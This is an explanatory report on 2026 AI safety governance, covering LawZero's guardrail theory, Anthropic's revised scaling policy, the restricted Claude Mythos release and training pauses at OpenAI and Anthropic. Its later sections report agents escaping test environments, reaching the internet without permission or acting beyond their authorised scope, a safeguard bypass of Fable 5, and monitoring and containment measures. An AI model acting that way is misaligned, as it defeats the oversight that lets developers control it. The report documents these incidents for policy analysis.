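By July 2026 LawZero had a formal argument that training is unlikely to give the predictor harmful aims of its own. The first step is to rewrite the training data so that, for example, the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" becomes a record that a particular person wrote it on a particular date. The predictor separately assigns a probability to the sentence being true. It can then learn from what people write without treating it as fact or copying their motives.

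The second step is never to reward the predictor for what its answers cause. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls this property consequence invariance. The predictor can learn to forecast the effects of an action, including the effects of releasing its own answer. But developers must not use those effects to train it, or even to choose between two versions by comparing their errors after their answers are released.

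Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. They prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R measures how common dangerous predictors are before training. It is their largest share in any group of predictors with about the same training error. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

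The proof is short, but it is hard to show that C and R are small. Bengio's team argues that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000). The team offers this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice the errors might be far from independent, because a single blind spot about manipulation could cause thousands of them.

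C should be small because training gives no reward for causing harm, but nobody can directly calculate C or R. Testers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not prove it. The theorem also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by poor data, or the safety of agents that use the predictor. The team has not yet specified a complete algorithm for rewriting the data and lists experiments on that step as future work.

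### Funding and adoption

LawZero started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Its backers included the Future of Life Institute, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. This funding would not pay for a Scientist AI at the frontier, so Bengio planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models and then persuade donors, governments or AI laboratories to fund a full-sized version.

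The Gates Foundation had joined the backers by January 2026, Infobae reports, and LawZero had recruited the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others to its board and advisory council. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and test core parts of Scientist AI at scale. Nvidia also sells chips to the companies that build agents, so the gift is weak evidence that the industry is moving away from them.

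No frontier developer appears to have adopted Scientist AI or put LawZero's guardrail into a product. OpenAI's own monitors also block some outputs, but they don't follow LawZero's training method. Without a full-sized version of Scientist AI, nobody can tell how well it would perform or how many customers would accept it in place of an agent. Bengio isn't relying on its commercial success. *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, a late 2026 CBS News interview, reported that he wanted companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable AI.

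## Anthropic's dropped promise to pause alone

No leading developer has promised to give up AI agents, but Anthropic once promised to stop training and releasing dangerous models, whatever its rivals did. Because the promise covered training as well as release, it also applied to agents that only Anthropic's own staff used. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, citing competition.

### The 2023 promise

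Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Version 2.2 (2025), summarizes the original as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks below acceptable levels.

The commitment relied on AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

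Anthropic amended the policy several times while keeping the promise to pause. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. That ability would instead prompt more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its level-3 security had to stop. Anthropic gave technical reasons for both changes, arguing for example that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. But the changes also meant the company could redefine what would make it pause.

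The thresholds were also hard to apply. In biology, the available tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, according to Anthropic's explanation as relayed in TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026). The company had hoped clear thresholds would help build public agreement on when to act, but ambiguous results could not do that.

### The new reasoning

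Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused to add safeguards while others continued without strong ones, Anthropic says, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced. The more careful ones could then no longer study safety at the frontier or do as much good for the public.

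The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The gap between the two depends on what the model can do. For models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard continuously. For AI that automates research, it recommends that developers make a strong case that even teams backed by leading states could not make a catastrophe much more likely by using or stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for threats, and assess its models' alignment.

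### When Anthropic would still delay

Appendix A, on commitments related to competitors, contains what remains of the pause. Its commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, those that Anthropic has concluded could dramatically accelerate AI research. The first three rows of the table come from the appendix, and the last row follows from what the appendix leaves out.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What Anthropic has committed to do |
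|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon develop a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs |
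| Strong evidence that a rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A rival has such a model or soon will, without strong evidence that it can contain the risk | No commitment to delay |

The situation in the last row may be the most common. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). With rivals that close, Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that none will soon catch up. Even if it did, a delay might last only as long as its lead, because a careless rival could end the obligation by catching up.

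Anthropic must still explain itself if it continues in that situation. The policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies continuing partly by pointing to the risk that rivals create anyway, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with theirs, describe the benefits of continuing, and say what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors. These requirements could make it harder to continue without a good reason, but the decision stays within Anthropic's own governance.

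### What later versions changed

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times between April and July 2026. The three scenarios in Appendix A of version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026) have the same wording as in February.

Version 3.1 added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases that the appendix does not cover. The company described this as mostly a clarification. The wording signals to rivals and the public that Anthropic might pause alone, but does not oblige it to do so. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

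The definition of "highly capable" changed more, which also changed when the commitments to delay would apply. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if it observes or expects the rate of AI progress to double. In the second case, automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

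Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain. Version 3.4 also excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress constant. A company could therefore automate much of its research without reaching the threshold.

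### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. If Anthropic pauses, its rivals will continue. This is an empirical forecast.
2. Anthropic will then lose its position at the frontier. This is also empirical and depends on how long the pause lasts.
3. Without that position, it will do less safety research and have less influence on policy. This is empirical too.
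4. The developers left in front will protect their models less well. This is an empirical comparison between companies.
5. A developer should judge its decision by the total risk from all developers, not just the risk from its own models. This is a value judgement.

The 2025 product launches make the first step plausible, though in Gan's model a restrained lab's rivals could slow down or speed up. Anthropic gave up the promise because it forecast that a pause would let a less careful rival take over. In version 3.0 it acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen".

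The third step is the least certain. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a company can influence others' safety practices while in second place or tied for first, and says that Amodei admits this. Amodei's own example is recruitment. When candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, those companies become more interested in adopting it. This requires Anthropic to be an attractive employer, but not to have the most capable model.

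Anthropic also gained policy influence while its promise to pause was in force. According to TuttoTech, Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. GovAI describes such frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This counts against the idea that a company loses influence by promising to pause, although it could still lose influence if a long pause cut its revenue.

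On the fourth step, TuttoTech reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief scientist, argued that stopping while others continued could let those with fewer protections set the pace of innovation. Anthropic is comparing itself with its competitors, and each company could believe it is the careful one. If they all reasoned this way, none would pause, even if most of them were wrong about their rivals.

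Better evidence about rivals would not settle the fifth step, because someone might believe that a company should not build a model that could cause a catastrophe even if another company will build one anyway. Amodei (2026) instead reasons from consequences, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or puts it in the hands of authoritarian powers. He also calls building it too fast reckless.

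### Karnofsky's defence and the loss of trust

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original promise, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. He thought people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

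Anthropic has met at least one of its new goals early. It planned to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. It finished on 6 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. This is some evidence that public goals can get safety work done without a threat to stop development. But Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and meeting it did not require giving up a product or falling behind competitors.

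In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this was harmful even if the promises were never strictly binding. He credits the company with announcing the change in advance, but thinks that breaking the promises has made future trust and coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between laboratories and governments. He also asks why any other company should make safety commitments if the company best known for them cannot keep its own.

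Karnofsky's point about the earlier wording fairly answers the charge that Anthropic had promised never to change course, but it does not show that the change was minor. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to revise a public commitment before continuing without adequate safeguards, whereas the current policy already allows it to continue.

Mowshowitz's second article on version 3.0 describes the new policy as a plan of action instead of a set of commitments. It also cites Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst. If Anthropic doesn't meet the standards it recommends for everyone, at least while it is ahead, Wildeford would take that as a sign that its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

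### A trigger that Anthropic measures itself

Anthropic also decides whether its models count as highly capable. The disagreement over its progress in 2026 shows how much judgement that involves.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed. Still, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed it by 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

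On 10 November Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of its current models. A day earlier, in a document published with Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, but outsiders cannot check the forecast because Anthropic has not published enough of the evidence.

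The determination brings the appendix closer to applying, because one of the appendix's scenarios covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". Anthropic didn't tell the commission which future models it meant or when it expected them, and it was still evaluating the implications. Even if Anthropic expects such a model within weeks, whether it must delay would still depend on what it knows about its rivals.

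Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern, that danger could grow gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. TuttoTech attributes the same fear to unnamed observers. The published estimates of Anthropic's acceleration illustrate how no single increase need look like the point at which to stop. They rose from at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.9 times in METR's assessment six weeks later, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

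A fixed threshold only partly solves this, since Anthropic could not tell from the old biology tests whether it had crossed one. Measurements also arrive late, and Anthropic acknowledged to the commission that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. A fixed threshold would at least have required a pause once the company accepted that it had crossed the threshold without adequate safeguards. The new policy requires Anthropic to assess the risk but leaves it more room to continue.

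### Rivals' conduct in other companies' frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also let their competitors' behaviour affect their safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

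The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. It recommends some safeguards to the whole industry because they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. Whether Google DeepMind adopts them may therefore depend on whether others do.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards when a rival behaves badly. Under Appendix A, Anthropic has no general duty to delay unless its rivals behave well or none is close. OpenAI's clause gives the public more to check because it requires an announcement and a minimum level of protection relative to the rival. Neither company promises to keep its strictest safeguards regardless of the competition. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow development without regulatory input, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid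 slowing development*.

### A promise that depends on every rival

A commitment that applies only when every close rival is careful may never apply. Suppose each rival has an 80% chance of being able to make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. With five rivals whose chances are independent, the condition is met only 33% of the time. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about each rival, which is hard to get when companies keep their best models and safety work secret.

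Which developers the condition covers depends on what "soon" means in the appendix. Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If "soon" means three months, Anthropic might need evidence about only a few American companies. If it means a year, the condition could also cover Chinese developers that publish their weights. Those developers would find it hard to argue that they had contained the risk of a model anyone can modify.

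The condition could also fail to produce a delay that every company would accept. If two developers had both adopted Appendix A and neither could yet make a strong safety argument, neither would have to delay, because the appendix requires a delay only when a developer has evidence that the other is safe. A promise to stop if the other also stopped would let them slow down together.

In June 2026 Anthropic moved closer to supporting a joint pause. It argued that one company pausing alone would change which company was in front but would not lead to wider deliberation, and it called for a joint mechanism that the participants could verify. If the companies stopped at the same time, none would have to wait for another to go first, and verification would give them the evidence they lacked about their rivals.

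The claim about deliberation is also a forecast, and it could be wrong. A lone pause that hurt Anthropic might still persuade regulators or competitors to take the danger more seriously. Anthropic's June position gives a good reason to prefer a joint pause, but it doesn't show that a lone one would be useless.

Although it had no obligation to slow down, Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Other companies still cannot rely on it to slow down again. They would have more reason to trust a conditional commitment if it named the rivals it covered, defined "soon" in months and let an outside body decide when its conditions were met.

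## Claude Mythos, held back from general release in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of a model called Claude Mythos Preview. A new policy took effect the same day, dropping Anthropic's promise to pause on its own. Within weeks, Anthropic was nonetheless acting on its own in withholding the model from ordinary customers because it was so good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. Ordinary customers had to wait until June for a version they could use.

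### From staff to about 50 partners

Early training results suggested that Mythos would be unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, in case it damaged the company's own systems. Staff then found that Mythos could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and exploit them without human help.

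A data leak revealed the model's existence in late March. Fortune (2026) quoted a draft announcement in which Anthropic planned to give defenders early access, so they could strengthen their software before attackers had similar tools.

Anthropic announced the plan on 7 April. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it listed 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and said that more than 40 other organisations would also get access. Some partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It restricted partners to security work, which mattered because one of them was Google, a rival frontier developer.

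Anthropic attributed Mythos's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, so the company could not easily remove one and keep the other. It planned to build safeguards that would detect and block dangerous outputs, and to try them first on a less capable Opus model. Customers who only wanted a better coding agent also had to wait. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, Mythos scored 77.8%, compared with 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*.

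Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to the technology site Tech Trenches. Mowshowitz describes the group in *AI #165* as users of an online forum.

### Sixteen days before GPT-5.5

The table counts how long Mythos stayed scarce, both from its first use inside Anthropic and from the public announcement.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since first internal use | Days since announcement |
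|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces limited access to Mythos Preview | 7 April | 42 | 0 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 58 | 16 |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, a public version of Mythos | 9 June | 105 | 63 |
| Z.ai releases the weights of GLM-5.3 | about 28 August | 185 | 143 |

GPT-5.5 belongs in the table because of its results in hacking tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI). In April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos became the first model to finish the 32-step simulated network attack that AISI later gave to GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

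The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 also averaged about 22 steps and finished the attack in three of ten attempts. In May AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In three of ten attempts, the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which the April version had failed to do.

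Six successes against three is weak evidence that the newer Mythos was better than GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally capable and had nine successes between them, chance would split those successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The industrial result makes it more likely that the newer Mythos was better, but AISI's evidence indicates that OpenAI had matched the first Mythos within weeks.

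In February, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that rate, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Two companies made a similar jump at almost the same time, which suggests that the advance did not depend on anything only Anthropic had. Delaying Mythos gave Anthropic no control over OpenAI's release.

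AISI's scores measure what a model can do, but OpenAI's safeguards may have kept ordinary customers from using all of that ability. According to Epoch AI, some sceptics argue that GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. That could mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, that OpenAI's safeguards worked, or that attackers needed more time to use the model.

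Anthropic was more worried about suppliers with no safeguards. On 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months. In October it said that the open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

### What the defenders repaired

By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Companies working on their own code repaired flaws fastest. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in version 148. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times the usual number of fixes. The update gives no total for repairs by partners.

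Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, could not keep up. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to them, and they had repaired 75, or 14%. A wider count from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, shows 97 confirmed repairs among 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. These figures are early, since Anthropic normally gives projects 90 days before it makes a flaw public, and it may have missed some repairs. But Anthropic acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

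Some of the findings were less serious than they first appeared. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 reported open-source flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating. The security company VulnCheck lists other reasons a finding may matter less, for example that someone had already discovered the flaw or that the affected component is unreachable.

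In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move". He complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but outsiders cannot check its totals while it does. Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's experience suggests otherwise, but it was not a controlled comparison. Mozilla tested the two models on different versions of Firefox and may have searched harder the second time.

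Defenders could do much of the repair work without Mythos. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a model already on general release. The delay was most valuable for flaws that only a stronger model could find and that defenders fixed before attackers had such a model. Anthropic's figures do not count these flaws separately. A repair also protects only the users who install it, and GLM-5.3 later turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users.

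In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz makes the strongest case for the delay. He argues that an open release would have given attackers unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software. He takes Anthropic's word for this, partly because so many large technology and security companies joined the project and a false claim would quickly have backfired. The May figures support a more modest claim. Companies with their own code and engineers gained some weeks of useful work, but most of the serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unfixed 18 days before it released a public version of Mythos.

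### Fable 5 and its suspension

Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations on 2 June. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for general release and knew of no other developer that had. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 to the public one week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from calling all existing safeguards insufficient to a public release, in less than three months. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch, so the safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June.

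Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day to a small group of defenders. Fable 5's classifiers block hacking requests, along with many harmless ones that look similar. Customers could now use the model for coding and research, but Anthropic still restricted its use for hacking. In October, Anthropic expanded a programme that gives qualifying security professionals one of three levels of access.

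Customers had Fable 5 for only three days. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

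Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the bypass in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Defenders had also lost access to Mythos 5 under the order, and only a set of American organisations had regained it by then.

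Anthropic published no figures on where Fable 5's users went. They could return to Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover, or use GPT-5.5. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few users could have built much on it, and Opus 4.8 was probably the easiest choice. Anthropic would have kept the customers who went back to it. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a developer withdrew all its agents for a year.

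The episode may still have changed how customers prepare. The law firm Steptoe advised against letting anything critical depend on a single model. A business that keeps a second supplier ready can leave more easily next time, which would raise the leakage rate if a developer gave up agents.

### What Anthropic gave up

In an October reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei listed the Mythos delay among nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also said that Anthropic's strategy of raising industry standards by example works only if the company is at the frontier.

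The size of that lead depends on the measure. Fifty-eight days after Anthropic's staff began using the first Mythos, OpenAI had a public model, GPT-5.5, that matched it on AISI's network attack test. OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 internally for some time before releasing it, so the gap between the two companies' internal models was probably shorter. Anthropic may have been further ahead in coding, but the scores published in April compare Mythos only with GPT-5.4.

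Anthropic kept its place at the frontier. In June, Steptoe described Fable 5 as the most capable model on the market. The $100 million in free use equaled about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue from July to September. Anthropic may have lost far more in missed sales in the spring, but no public estimate of those sales exists.

Anthropic may have lacked the computing power to serve many more customers, and R&D World argues that this shortage probably also influenced the decision to restrict Mythos. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped customers from using Claude subscriptions to run other companies' agent software. Its chat website had been available 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, which implies about 27 hours of outages. If Anthropic was short of chips, it gave up less by restricting the model. But this evidence is circumstantial, and a shortage would not explain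 why Anthropic doubled its safeguards team or continued to restrict hacking after June.

Tech Trenches is more suspicious. It notes that Anthropic's 2026 warnings tended to come close to a product launch or a financing event, though it admits it has no proof that anyone timed them. Anthropic launched so many products that year that almost any warning would have fallen near a launch.

Anthropic's staff could use Mythos throughout the delay, so the risks of internal use remained. Early internal versions took a few problematic actions, according to the system card. Anthropic concluded that Mythos did not dramatically change the risk from automated AI research, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. In November 2026, by contrast, the company held back some newer models and postponed a training run.

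## Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, and what rivals did

In the training pauses of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling agents but slowed work on the models that would replace them. This was roughly the reverse of what happened when Anthropic withheld Mythos, which its staff had and ordinary customers did not. The pauses are poor evidence of where people go when a supplier leaves, because customers kept their products. They are better evidence of whether rivals also slow down or use the time to get ahead.

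Security failures prompted the first pauses. In mid-2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached external systems without permission. Pausing the riskiest training and testing could make similar failures less likely.

### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each project before letting it resume. By 30 July, Altman had said that the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios reported.

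On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, but gave no start or end date. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI later disclosed in its post *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the largest run on 28 August.

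Some work at OpenAI slowed further because of concern about Astra, its next flagship model. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, one above High in its Preparedness Framework. Work on Astra then had to meet OpenAI's strictest security rules. Safety and alignment projects moved to the new systems first, and many other projects were still waiting on 18 August.

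OpenAI used the time to isolate risky work from the internet and to extend its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff should stop the work unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

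### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 31 August. For several weeks, it had stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, traces the decision to two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

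Anthropic described new protections but did not tie the restart to a published test that outsiders could repeat. One of the protections is a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Some of this work began before the incidents, as the company had been moving about 150 product engineers onto security since April.

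OpenAI and Anthropic each had good reason to pause training that summer whatever the other did, because each had just had its own security failure. OpenAI's pause may still have made Anthropic's easier, because Anthropic could see that its closest rival was also losing time. Some people in the industry credited the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which both companies had endorsed. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wondered whether the petition had succeeded, but hoped that next time companies would act before losing control of anything.

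### Eleven days in September

OpenAI halted training again on 20 September, 23 days after restarting its largest run. A research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and then stopped other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

During this halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company fixed. It also improved how it monitors agents and shuts them down. OpenAI said the tests had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company resumed RL and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. It described the restart as covering internal use,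 so customers had probably kept their access throughout.

The public learned of the restart on 23 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A rival that had stopped alongside OpenAI could have waited 22 days without knowing OpenAI was training again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

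OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal. This came closer to declining to sell an agent than either training pause did. Customers missed a better model, but they still had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun selling earlier in September.

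### Anthropic postpones its next model

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The main purpose was to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it needed more time.

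Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a sceptical article about the essay.

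Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others are due to follow, including some who led work on capabilities, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, which leaves Anthropic free to end them. In the rest of his essay, he argues for laws that would bind Anthropic's rivals too.

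Anthropic kept its existing products on sale and continued its research. It could also keep improving models it had already pretrained, as Z.ai had done with GLM-5.3.

### What appeared while they waited

The table lists notable releases by competitors during or just after each halt. Reuters gives the date for Claude Opus 5.5, and 9to5Google gives the date for Gemini 4 Argon.

| Halt | Competitors' releases | Did a competitor also halt? |
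|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause, under way by 30 July, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced 14 August, with weights about two weeks later | Anthropic paused some RL for several weeks after its own incidents |
| Anthropic's summer pause, several weeks, disclosed 31 August | GLM-5.3, then OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September | OpenAI had also paused some RL after the Hugging Face break-in |
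| OpenAI's September halt, 20 September to 1 October | Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access, on 30 September | None known |
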